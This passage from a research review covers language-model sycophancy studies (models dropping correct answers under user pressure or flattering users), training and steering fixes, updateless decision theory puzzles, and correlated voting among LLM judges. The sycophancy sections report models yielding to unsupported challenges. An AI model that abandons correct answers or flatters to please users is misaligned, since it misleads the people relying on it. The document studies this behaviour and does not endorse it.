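where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A higher d′ means that the model discriminates better, and a higher c means that it is more reluctant to concede. Suppose a model accepts 80% of right challenges and 20% of wrong ones. After its developer tells it to be firmer, it accepts 50% and 5%. The fall from 20% to 5% looks like progress, but d′ has barely changed (1.68 before and 1.64 after), while c has risen from 0 to 0.82. The model has become more reluctant without getting any better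 at telling good challenges from bad.

Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only if re-checking it, or something checkable from the user, supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily the models conceded, and it made only one of them better at telling when a change was warranted. Citations that the models couldn't look up made five of them readier to concede and four worse at telling when they should. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 models could tell this well.

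### Training small models to resist, to update, or both

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both kinds of revision before and after training. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known facts (PopQA), claims to mark as true or false (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a short reference note supporting the right answer.

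Before training, the four models' average yielding rates ranged from 17% to 74%, and their average updating rates ranged from 54% to 64%. The updating rates were only 40% to 56% when the user presented that note as their own opinion.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. They trained one version on pairs that taught it to keep a right answer under pressure, another on pairs that taught it to adopt the right answer when it received evidence, and a third on both sets. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change in yielding, which should be negative, followed by the change in updating on a reference note, which should be positive.

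| Questions | Trained to resist | Trained to update | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

On PopQA, training the model to resist pressure also made it update on evidence more often, but on the true-or-false claims it made the model far less responsive to evidence. Training the model to update made it yield to pressure more on three of the four sets.

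Resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Training on both resistance and updating improved every measure in 9 of the 16 combinations and made at least one measure worse in the other 7. These counts include very small changes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B counts as having a trade-off on TruthfulQA because it updated 3 points less often when the user presented the note as an opinion, a difference of about two answers on a test set of only 120 questions.

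Resistance training also backfired on Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training. After DPO, it yielded more on all four question sets. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers instead, it yielded less on three of the four. The effect of resistance training can therefore depend on the training method.

To look for a cause, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed when a message changed the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most important for updating on evidence. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' activations in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the average shifts ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. But the researchers compared both kinds of message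 with a conversation that had no second message, so some of the overlap may be a response to any second message. A comparison with a neutral message would have removed that part.

Ma and colleagues propose steering the model's activations after subtracting from each direction the part it shares with the other. They called a setting selective if it increased updating on both kinds of note without increasing yielding. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating on reference notes rose by 4.5. These figures come from the best of many settings on a small test, so chance may have contributed to them. Ma and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

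### Sycophancy as too much trust in a claim

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests why yielding to pressure and updating on evidence might go together. It argues that a model that accepts a user's false claim is at least partly treating the claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that the model is seeking the user's approval.

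In one study, four commercial models received exam questions they had previously answered correctly, along with a statement in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the statement came from a credible source, such as a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from, say, a friend of the user.

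In another test, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The user's false claims had about as much effect as when the user could see the answers. The models could distinguish the two situations, and did so in a separate task where the difference mattered. This is good evidence that they weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader. Training for approval could still be the original cause, since it could leave a habit that persists even when the user can't see the answers.

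Models that resisted users' claims also tended to resist claims from sources described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of the sources' claims, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. These rates don't show which model judged the claims better, because half of the claims corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. A model that followed every claim would end up right half the time, as would a model that followed none.

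Instructions against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user, reduced both rates, and steering did the same in two open models. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

To test for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues deleted some of the open models' parameters, or weights. They used 512 examples of sycophancy to estimate which weights most supported it, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, out of billions. On new questions with familiar wordings, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. The models' general abilities changed little.

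None of the 512 examples involved an outside source, but the deletion also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim increased the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after the deletion.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Right claim from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

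In Llama, the deletion weakened the effect of useful corrections by 53% and of the user's wrong claims by only 35%. In Qwen, the figures were 25% and 42%, so the effect of reducing sycophancy on useful corrections differs between models. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same. Sycophancy and accepting reliable claims therefore depend on some of the same weights, but also on many different ones.

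The link may also be limited to factual claims. The researchers tested the same deletion on feedback sycophancy (excessive praise for a user's work) and social sycophancy (excessive support for a user's feelings or moral views), and found no consistent sign of a shared mechanism. The average score for positive feedback rose from 49.4 to 49.9 in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 in Qwen, so the models flattered more, if anything. Making a model less deferential about facts may therefore not make it less flattering.

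### Writing down the reasons before the complaint arrives

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes a method that needs no training. Before reading the user's reply, the model privately lists the main claims its work depends on, the evidence for each (such as a passed test) and the probability that each is right. It then handles the reply according to these rules:

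- If a claim has a probability of at least 50% and the complaint is vague, keep the work and ask what went wrong.
- If such a claim meets a specific complaint, check it, and revise only if the check finds an error.
- If a claim has a lower probability, fix it when the complaint is specific, and ask a question when it is unclear which claim the user means.

Bui tested the method on five of Google's Gemini models. When a user complained about computer code without naming a fault, the models wrongly reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements. With the method, they reversed 0.02%. That result concerns only pressure, but another experiment on finished reports and calculations included valid corrections too:

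| Method | Correct work spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Faulty work fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

The difference between 96% and 92% is one case out of 25. Most of the effect came from the timing of the record, apparently because a model tends to discount its earlier checks once it has read a complaint.

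The method had less of an advantage over simply telling the models to be stubborn. Bui gave four of the models hints on hard exam questions. Half the hints were valid and half were mistaken, and the score was the average of the share of valid hints accepted and the share of mistaken hints resisted. The method scored 6 to 7 points higher than no intervention, but at most 2.4 points higher than the most stubborn instruction.

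In some settings, the method also made models ignore more real faults. Bui had reviewers challenge finished code and used hidden tests to determine whether each complaint was valid. With the method, all four models tested spoiled correct work less often, but they also left more valid bug reports without any edit. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share left unedited rose from 16.7% to 38.5%. It still completed more tasks (26.4%, up from 13.5%), as did two of the other three models. On SycEval, a test of academic and medical questions with both right and wrong challenges, the average of the success rates for the two kinds of challenge fell for four of the five models, by up to 7 points.

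### Training on good and bad challenges

An earlier approach was to train models on examples of both kinds of revision. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and generate several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers it contained or led to, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. One version of the training used equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion, and two others used only one kind. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

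| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

Training models only to resist challenges made them reject too many good ones. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad challenges, training on both kinds raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Resist-only training looks best when measured only on misinformation, but it made the model much less accurate even before anyone challenged it. The size of that drop varied greatly between training runs.

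The balanced training seems to have taught models to compare answers. They switched mainly when they found the proposed answer more plausible than their own. This works for trivia, where a model may recognise the right answer once someone mentions it. It would be less useful for the bridge, because a model can't know about a new welding fault until someone reports it.

### Is the loss built in?

The loss of updating on evidence could come from how models work or from crude training data. The shared neurons and weights support the first explanation, as does Shapira and colleagues' finding that both rates fell together. But they intervened with instructions, steering and deletion, none of which taught a model when to change its answer. They suggest that targeted training might separate the two behaviours.

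Ma and colleagues trained models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence, and still found trade-offs in 7 of 16 cases. This is the strongest evidence that the problem is hard to remove. But their training data was simple. For Llama-3.1-8B, it combined 336 examples of resisting with 875 of updating, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced the two. Every reference note supported the right answer, so a model could also do well by trusting anything that looked like one. Consistency training can use even narrower data. The suggestions in Chua and colleagues' examples were random, so their model had no reason to learn which ones were worth following.

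Crude training data therefore better explains much of the loss, although the shared machinery probably makes the loss more likely when training rewards only resistance. The GPT-6 results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off, since those models accepted correct challenges much more readily than wrong ones. But the users in Basta and colleagues' study mostly offered assertions and citations that the models couldn't check, so the models may have succeeded by re-examining the question themselves. A model that can do this may still misjudge how much weight to give a fact it can learn only from the user.

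## Should an agent settle its answer before the evidence arrives?

The earlier sections treated it as a mistake to keep an answer after relevant evidence arrives. But some decision theorists argue that an agent should sometimes learn a fact, believe it completely, and still act on the plan that looked best beforehand. Their argument is about actions, not beliefs, and starts from an imaginary game.

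### Paying after losing a coin toss

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a being called Omega, which is always honest and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails, and you will never play again.

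| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is clearly the better policy before the toss, but once the coin lands tails, it loses you $100 and gains you nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have committed to paying by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused.

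An agent that updates gives tails a probability of 100% and refuses. An *updateless* agent pays. It chooses a policy π, which specifies what to do after each possible observation, to maximise

Σ over w of P(w) × U(w, π)

where P(w) is the probability it gave to world w before observing anything, and U(w, π) is what the policy earns in that world. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and its policy uses that fact, since it pays only on tails. But when it compares policies, it still gives heads a weight of 50%.

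In most situations, an updateless agent acts the same way as one that updates. The bridge forecaster from earlier sections gets an expected Brier score of 0.210 by staying at 70% whatever the inspectors report, and 0.178 by following Bayes' rule. No policy has an expected score below 0.178, so an updateless forecaster would follow Bayes' rule too.

The two agents differ only when what an agent would do in one case affects what it receives in another. Omega's prediction creates such a link, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If Omega is right with probability q, paying is worth $5,000q − $50 on average and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 50.5%. The bets that exploited the bridge forecaster's plan to ignore Bayes' rule had no such link, so they don't settle whether an agent should pay Omega.

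One variant makes the case for paying look stronger, but it is less decisive than it looks. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing. But if you know that you would make the same choice either way, you can expect paying to bring you the $10,000 in the real world, even if you don't care about the side that didn't come up.

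A defender of refusing can say that the refuser's only problem was having no chance to make a binding commitment. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory this way in cases where agents who can't bind themselves make a disastrous series of choices. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

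Refusing to pay is not necessarily inconsistent either, because an agent that foresees its own refusal never plans to pay and so never breaks a plan. But if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would choose to become an agent that pays.

A reader of Nesov's post replied with "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, so p must be below about 33%. Even after Omega has appeared, an updateless agent bases its choice on the value of p from before it met either of them, whatever it has learned since.

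### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory; Demski, 2024) explores a problem in which Omega returns every week to ask you for another $100, always because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that you would have paid on tails.

For an updateless agent, the choice between "pay forever" and "refuse forever" has the same structure as the choice between "pay once" and "refuse once". The chances are the same, and the payoffs differ only in scale. (Demski assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much money the agent has, and that later dollars count for less, which keeps the totals finite.) An agent that pays in the first week must therefore pay every week. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000, even though it has known all along that the coin toss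 went the other way.

Demski also replaces the coin with a digit of π. An updateless agent that starts out unsure of the digit would still pay after calculating it, although paying helps only in a world that it now knows is logically impossible.

Some readers were happy to pay every week. One pointed out that the game is hardly different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example would mostly persuade people who already agreed.

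### Why an updateless agent may never learn

When philosophers say that updateless agents pay Omega, they assume the agent started with the probabilities stated in the problem. A real agent starts with a wide range of possibilities and has to find out what situation it is in. In a second, more persuasive example, Demski imagines an agent that initially gave equal chances to being born on Earth and in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updating agent everywhere else.

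The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. By its original probabilities, a policy of paying is worth half of $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards offer, so the agent refuses if they offer more than $4,950. It does so even if it is certain that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard, because it still gives Lizard World a weight of 50%. An agent that starts with a broad range of possibilities will include many such worlds, and could spend its life obeying demands made in worlds it knows it isn't in.

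One reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, because someone who starts out confident that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples may never eat one. Demski replied that an updating agent can at least become less confident in such a god as evidence comes in, while an updateless agent's original probabilities are fixed. This is a real difference, although updating doesn't help if the god's existence would leave no evidence.

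Demski proposes two conditions that would make an agent learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original probabilities, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what those probabilities would become after updating on each new observation.

- *Learning-UDT* requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning* requires the agent at time t to choose the policy that is best according to an earlier set of probabilities, P with subscript f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit. The agent may lag behind what it knows, but it eventually acts on every fact.

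Learning-UDT requires that an agent's decisions eventually be best by its original probabilities and by all the later ones. No agent can meet this condition in the game with one coin, where the original probabilities always favour paying and the updated ones always favour refusing. The condition therefore works only for agents whose original probabilities rule out such lasting links between worlds.

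Eventual Learning is easier to satisfy. For example, suppose an agent always acts on what it knew halfway through its life so far, and Omega first appears in week 10. If Omega uses the same coin every week, the agent pays ten times and stops in week 20, when it starts to act on the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never acts on the latest result in time to refuse, so it keeps paying on tails and earns $4,950 a week on average. Without the lag, the agent would still satisfy the condition, but it would be an ordinary updating agent. Demski offers both conditions mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires either.

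### Objections to making the agent learn

Demski presents the objections as a conversation with a critic. The critic says that an updateless agent gives up something on Earth only when its policy gains more elsewhere, so a learning condition requires it to ignore good reasons. Demski replies that a reason that depends on the agent's original probabilities is only as good as those probabilities. Textbook problems make this easy to miss because they assume those probabilities are right.

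The critic also says that any agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself as an updateless one. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its design, and that one with broad starting probabilities would probably change itself too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. These results depend on their assumptions, so they don't show that an agent troubled by lizards would want to stay as it is.

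Finally, the critic says that an agent must trust its starting probabilities. Demski responds by imagining that we are building an updateless AI with exactly the right goals. The critic would give it humanity's starting probabilities, but nobody knows precisely what those are. Suppose there are two candidates, and using the wrong one, or even a mixture of the two, would be catastrophic. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which is right and act on that. This is a strong reply, because even a defender of updatelessness wants the agent to update about which probabilities to start from. But it doesn't determine which other facts the agent should act on.

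Demski also sketches a compromise in which the possible worlds bargain with each other. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times, with one coin flip deciding all five visits. If you pay k times, you end up with $500 + $10,000k in the heads world and $500 − $100k in the tails world. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of the two amounts, which is highest when you pay twice ($20,500 × $300). Paying once and paying every time are no longer isomorphic, because each payment is a bigger sacrifice for the tails world than the one before. Demski acknowledges that the tails world gets nothing in return for paying, so it has no reason to bargain unless this deal is part of a larger one.

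Some researchers are more optimistic about combining learning with updateless behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the exact truth, basically solves counterfactual mugging and similar problems.

### Learning against commitment

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the conflict between responding to evidence and committing in advance is unavoidable. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond better to its situation, but other agents may exploit that dependence. If it ignores the fact instead, it can make firm commitments, which may turn out to be bad. No rule for choosing between these options works for all starting beliefs.

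The game of chicken is the clearest example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve. A driver who swerves whenever the other goes straight avoids a crash, but an opponent who knows this will go straight. A driver who commits to going straight may scare the other into swerving. If both reason this way, each has an incentive to commit before thinking further about the other, and they crash.

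Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written extensively on decision theory, replied that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information. For such an agent, learning means responding to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't hurt it unless another agent punishes it for knowing, which normally leaves that other agent worse off too. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything. But it has to decide in advance which facts may affect its actions, using whatever beliefs it has at the time. Yudkowsky is right about what updatelessness means, but two drivers who each start out believing that the other is timid can still both follow their best policies and collide.

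Other readers suggested ways to limit the damage. One was for agents to act on everything they calculate but stay updateless about what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would do badly if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin. Soto doubted that all agents would accept this rule, since some might gain by breaking it. He also argued that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation.

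Another suggestion was to go straight just often enough that bullying doesn't benefit the bully. Suppose a driver gets 2 points for going straight while the other swerves, 1 point if both swerve, and −10 for a crash. If you respond to a bully by going straight with probability p, the bully averages 2 − 12p, which is less than the 1 point for both swerving when p is above 1/12. This could discourage bullies who can predict your policy, but you would sometimes crash with those who can't. Soto also asked why the other driver should accept your idea of a fair outcome instead of punishing you for trying to enforce it.

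### A calculator that seems too convincing

An agent that updates on evidence can also choose badly in a simple bet if it counts the effects of its choice in a particular way. Suppose you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true. You check it on a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and it says "true". Your probability should now be 99%. Someone offers you a bet in which you win $1 if the statement is true and lose $1,000 if it is false. At 99%, you would lose $9.01 on average, so you should refuse.

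Now suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you, each with a calculator and the same offer. You care about the total winnings of all the copies, and you know that every copy whose calculator says "true" will choose as you do. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what you should expect to happen given that you take it, so it counts the winnings of all these copies. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose $1,000 each. Using your updated probabilities, the bet appears to be worth

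0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N

By this reasoning, you would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, which makes sense only for someone who is 99.99% sure.

The mistake is to use the calculator's answer twice. It first raises the probability from 50% to 99%, and then it determines how many copies are betting. Using it only once gives the right decision, whichever use you keep:

| Method | Probability that the statement is true | Copies betting if true / false | Value of the bet |
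|---|---|---|---|
| Update, count only yourself | 99% | 1 / 1 | −$9.01 |
| Don't update, count the copies | 50% | 0.99N / 0.01N | −$4.51N |
| Update and count the copies | 99% | 0.99N / 0.01N | +$0.88N |

An agent that counts its copies should therefore skip the separate update. It still demands the odds Bayes' rule recommends, because the number of copies seeing each answer already reflects the evidence.

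Double counting loses money, even though, as one reader argued in its defense, more copies bet when the statement is true. Suppose 1,000 copies consider two statements, one true and one false. The 990 copies that see "true" for the true statement win $990 in total, but the ten that see "true" for the false one lose $10,000.

Another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning could teach AI systems this mistake. Suppose the 1,000 copies are AI agents, and each receives the group's total winnings as its reward. After betting, 990 agents receive a reward of $990 each and ten lose $10,000 each. The average reward for betting is $880, so training would encourage the agents to bet even though the group loses money.

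### Isomorphism as a principle of decision theory

The same double count can occur in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always expected to wake up. Others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

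In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) avoids this dispute by asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She decides on Sunday the most she will pay and keeps to that limit when she wakes. If she wants the largest total profit, she should pay up to £2/3, because at price x she gains 2(1 − x) on tails, when she wakes twice, and loses x on heads. If she cares about the average profit per awakening, she gains only 1 − x on tails and should pay up to £1/2. If a Beauty who wanted the largest total also raised her probability of tails to 2/3 on waking, she would count the second awakening twice and pay up to £0.80.

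This reasoning doesn't work if Beauty cares only about what happens to her in her current awakening, because her Sunday self may not share her goals. For this case, Armstrong uses isomorphism. Suppose two situations have the same possible worlds, probabilities, numbers of agents and choices, and the agents' decisions are linked in the same way (here, Beauty must choose the same way on both awakenings). If each agent also gives each outcome the same value in both situations, the agents should make the same decisions in both. A selfish Beauty who buys the ticket loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, as does one who cares about the average, so she should also pay up to £1/2.

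Armstrong tightened this principle after publishing it in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). A reader noticed that the original wording allowed the same people to be spread over a different number of worlds, which changes the average within each world. Armstrong then also required the worlds and the number of people in each to match.

Another reader questioned the result for selfish agents. Suppose organisers toss a coin and tell 99 of 100 people how it landed, but tell the other person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. But if you average only over the people who heard "heads", each outcome has the same weight however many people heard it, and you should pay at most 50p. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right price. It does, but someone must then decide whom to include in the average before applying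 the principle.

A revised version of Armstrong's paper changed the result for some selfish agents. It imagines two people who are identical except for their names, Beauty and Snow White. On tails, both exist. On heads, only one does, and each is equally likely to be the one. The table shows what buying the ticket at price x is worth to Beauty:

| World | Chance | Cares about total | Cares about average | Selfish, values only Beauty | Selfish, values whichever one exists on heads |
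|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A selfish agent can therefore match either of the unselfish ones, depending on whether "Beauty" and "Snow White" are just labels or refer to a difference that she cares about. We can't use the isomorphism principle to decide which, since it applies only after someone has written down what each outcome is worth. The same difficulty arose when researchers turned games into stories for language models, because a story about friends could change what a player valued.

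The principle also assumes that an agent should treat its copies' decisions as linked to its own. Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by what it causes, would object, because buying a ticket on Monday doesn't cause a purchase on Tuesday. Armstrong anticipates this objection and argues that even they would want everyone else, including their own future copies, to follow the principle.

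## When does agreement between answers improve a decision?

In the calculator example, each copy's calculator gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of the others. If three copies compared results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. A majority vote over a language model's answers to one question relies on the same idea. But repeated answers from one model often contain the same mistake, so voting can help much less.

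### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the benefit of voting in 1785. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 35.2%, so voting makes bad voters worse. With nine voters, the two figures become 90.1% and 26.7%. For any odd number M of voters with accuracy p, the formula is

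P(majority right) = Σ from k = (M + 1)/2 to M of C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. As M grows, this approaches 100% if p is above 50% and 0% if p is below 50%. When a question has more than two possible answers, the voters can succeed with an accuracy below 50%, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

Whether voting helps depends on the voters' accuracy on the particular question, which can be very different from their average accuracy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three-quarters of yes-or-no questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, like that of the voters above. But a majority vote over three of its answers is right only 73.6% of the time, and no number of answers can raise that above 75%. On the difficult quarter of the questions, adding more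 answers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Counting the votes that are really separate

Researchers measure shared errors by their average correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one voter's errors tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if the voters always go wrong together. The average of N equally correlated votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

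*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) points out that eight answers with a correlation ρ of 0.3 count as only about 2.6 independent answers. Adding more answers soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here. For the model that is right 90% of the time on some questions and 10% on others, ρ is 0.57, so even a thousand answers count as fewer than two.

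Panels of language models that judge other systems' answers have a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous vote by ten judges provides no more evidence than 3.51 independent judges would.

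Voting can improve a decision even when the effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges of product labels amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family is more useful than adding another from the same family.

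Giving voters different prompts to make their errors more varied did not clearly improve results when Nitarach tested it with the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With eight answers to a single prompt, the vote solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of four different prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. The new prompts were also less accurate when used alone, which may have offset any benefit from more varied errors. The choice of model mattered much more. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight answers, solved only 31.0 problems on average.

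Giving each classifier different information can make a majority vote slightly more accurate. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers identify who is speaking in recordings of city council meetings. They use the same underlying model but receive different examples and context. They were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so the classifiers must still have had many errors in common.

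### How widely the wrong answers are spread

Another way to vary the input is to ask equivalent questions. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) did this with charts. A program drew each set of data in eight styles, with different fonts, colours and plotting software, so the correct answer was known and stayed the same across styles. Three small open models that can read images answered a question about each chart.

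Combining the answers to the eight drawings of the chart gave the right result 62–70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56–64% for combining eight answers to a single drawing. Redrawing the chart helped because some errors depended on the drawing's style, but it couldn't correct a misreading that occurred in every style.

The researchers also worked out when agreement guarantees a right answer. Let P(right) be the chance that the model gives the right answer across all the styles, and let β be the chance that it gives its most common wrong answer. The spread of its errors is

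L = (1 − P(right)) / β

L is the total share of wrong answers, 1 − P(right), divided by β, the share of the most common wrong answer. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 2 if they are split evenly between two alternatives. Since β equals (1 − P(right)) / L, it can't be more than 1/L, so any answer with a share above 1/L must be right. If errors are spread evenly over three alternatives, a share above a third is enough. If there is only one wrong alternative, even near-total agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

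The errors in the experiment were fairly concentrated. When the most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which gives thresholds of 75% and 67%. L was exactly 1 in 27–31% of these cases, so no amount of agreement could have guaranteed the answer.

A threshold of 75% would not be a safe general rule either, because it is the median, so about half of the cases need at least that much agreement. Even at the highest level of agreement, the models were right only 86–92% of the time. The most common answer's share also tends to be too high in a small sample. If a model's true chances of giving four answers are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the most common answer in a sample of eight will have an average share of about 54%. L can be calculated only from questions with known answers, so anyone using it on other questions has to assume that the errors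 there are similarly spread.

Khanbayov and Kurban then fine-tuned one model on its own most common answers. On unfamiliar types of chart, its answers agreed more often in all five runs, but its accuracy on single drawings fell by 8 to 19 points. Other researchers had reported gains from similar training on ordinary images, so the effect may depend on how often the most common answer is right before training.

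### How well agreement predicts a right answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They asked each question 50 times, using four-option science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

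The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. At least 80% of its answers were the same on 77% of the science cases, but the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, its shared answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with that level of agreement. In a smaller check on newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

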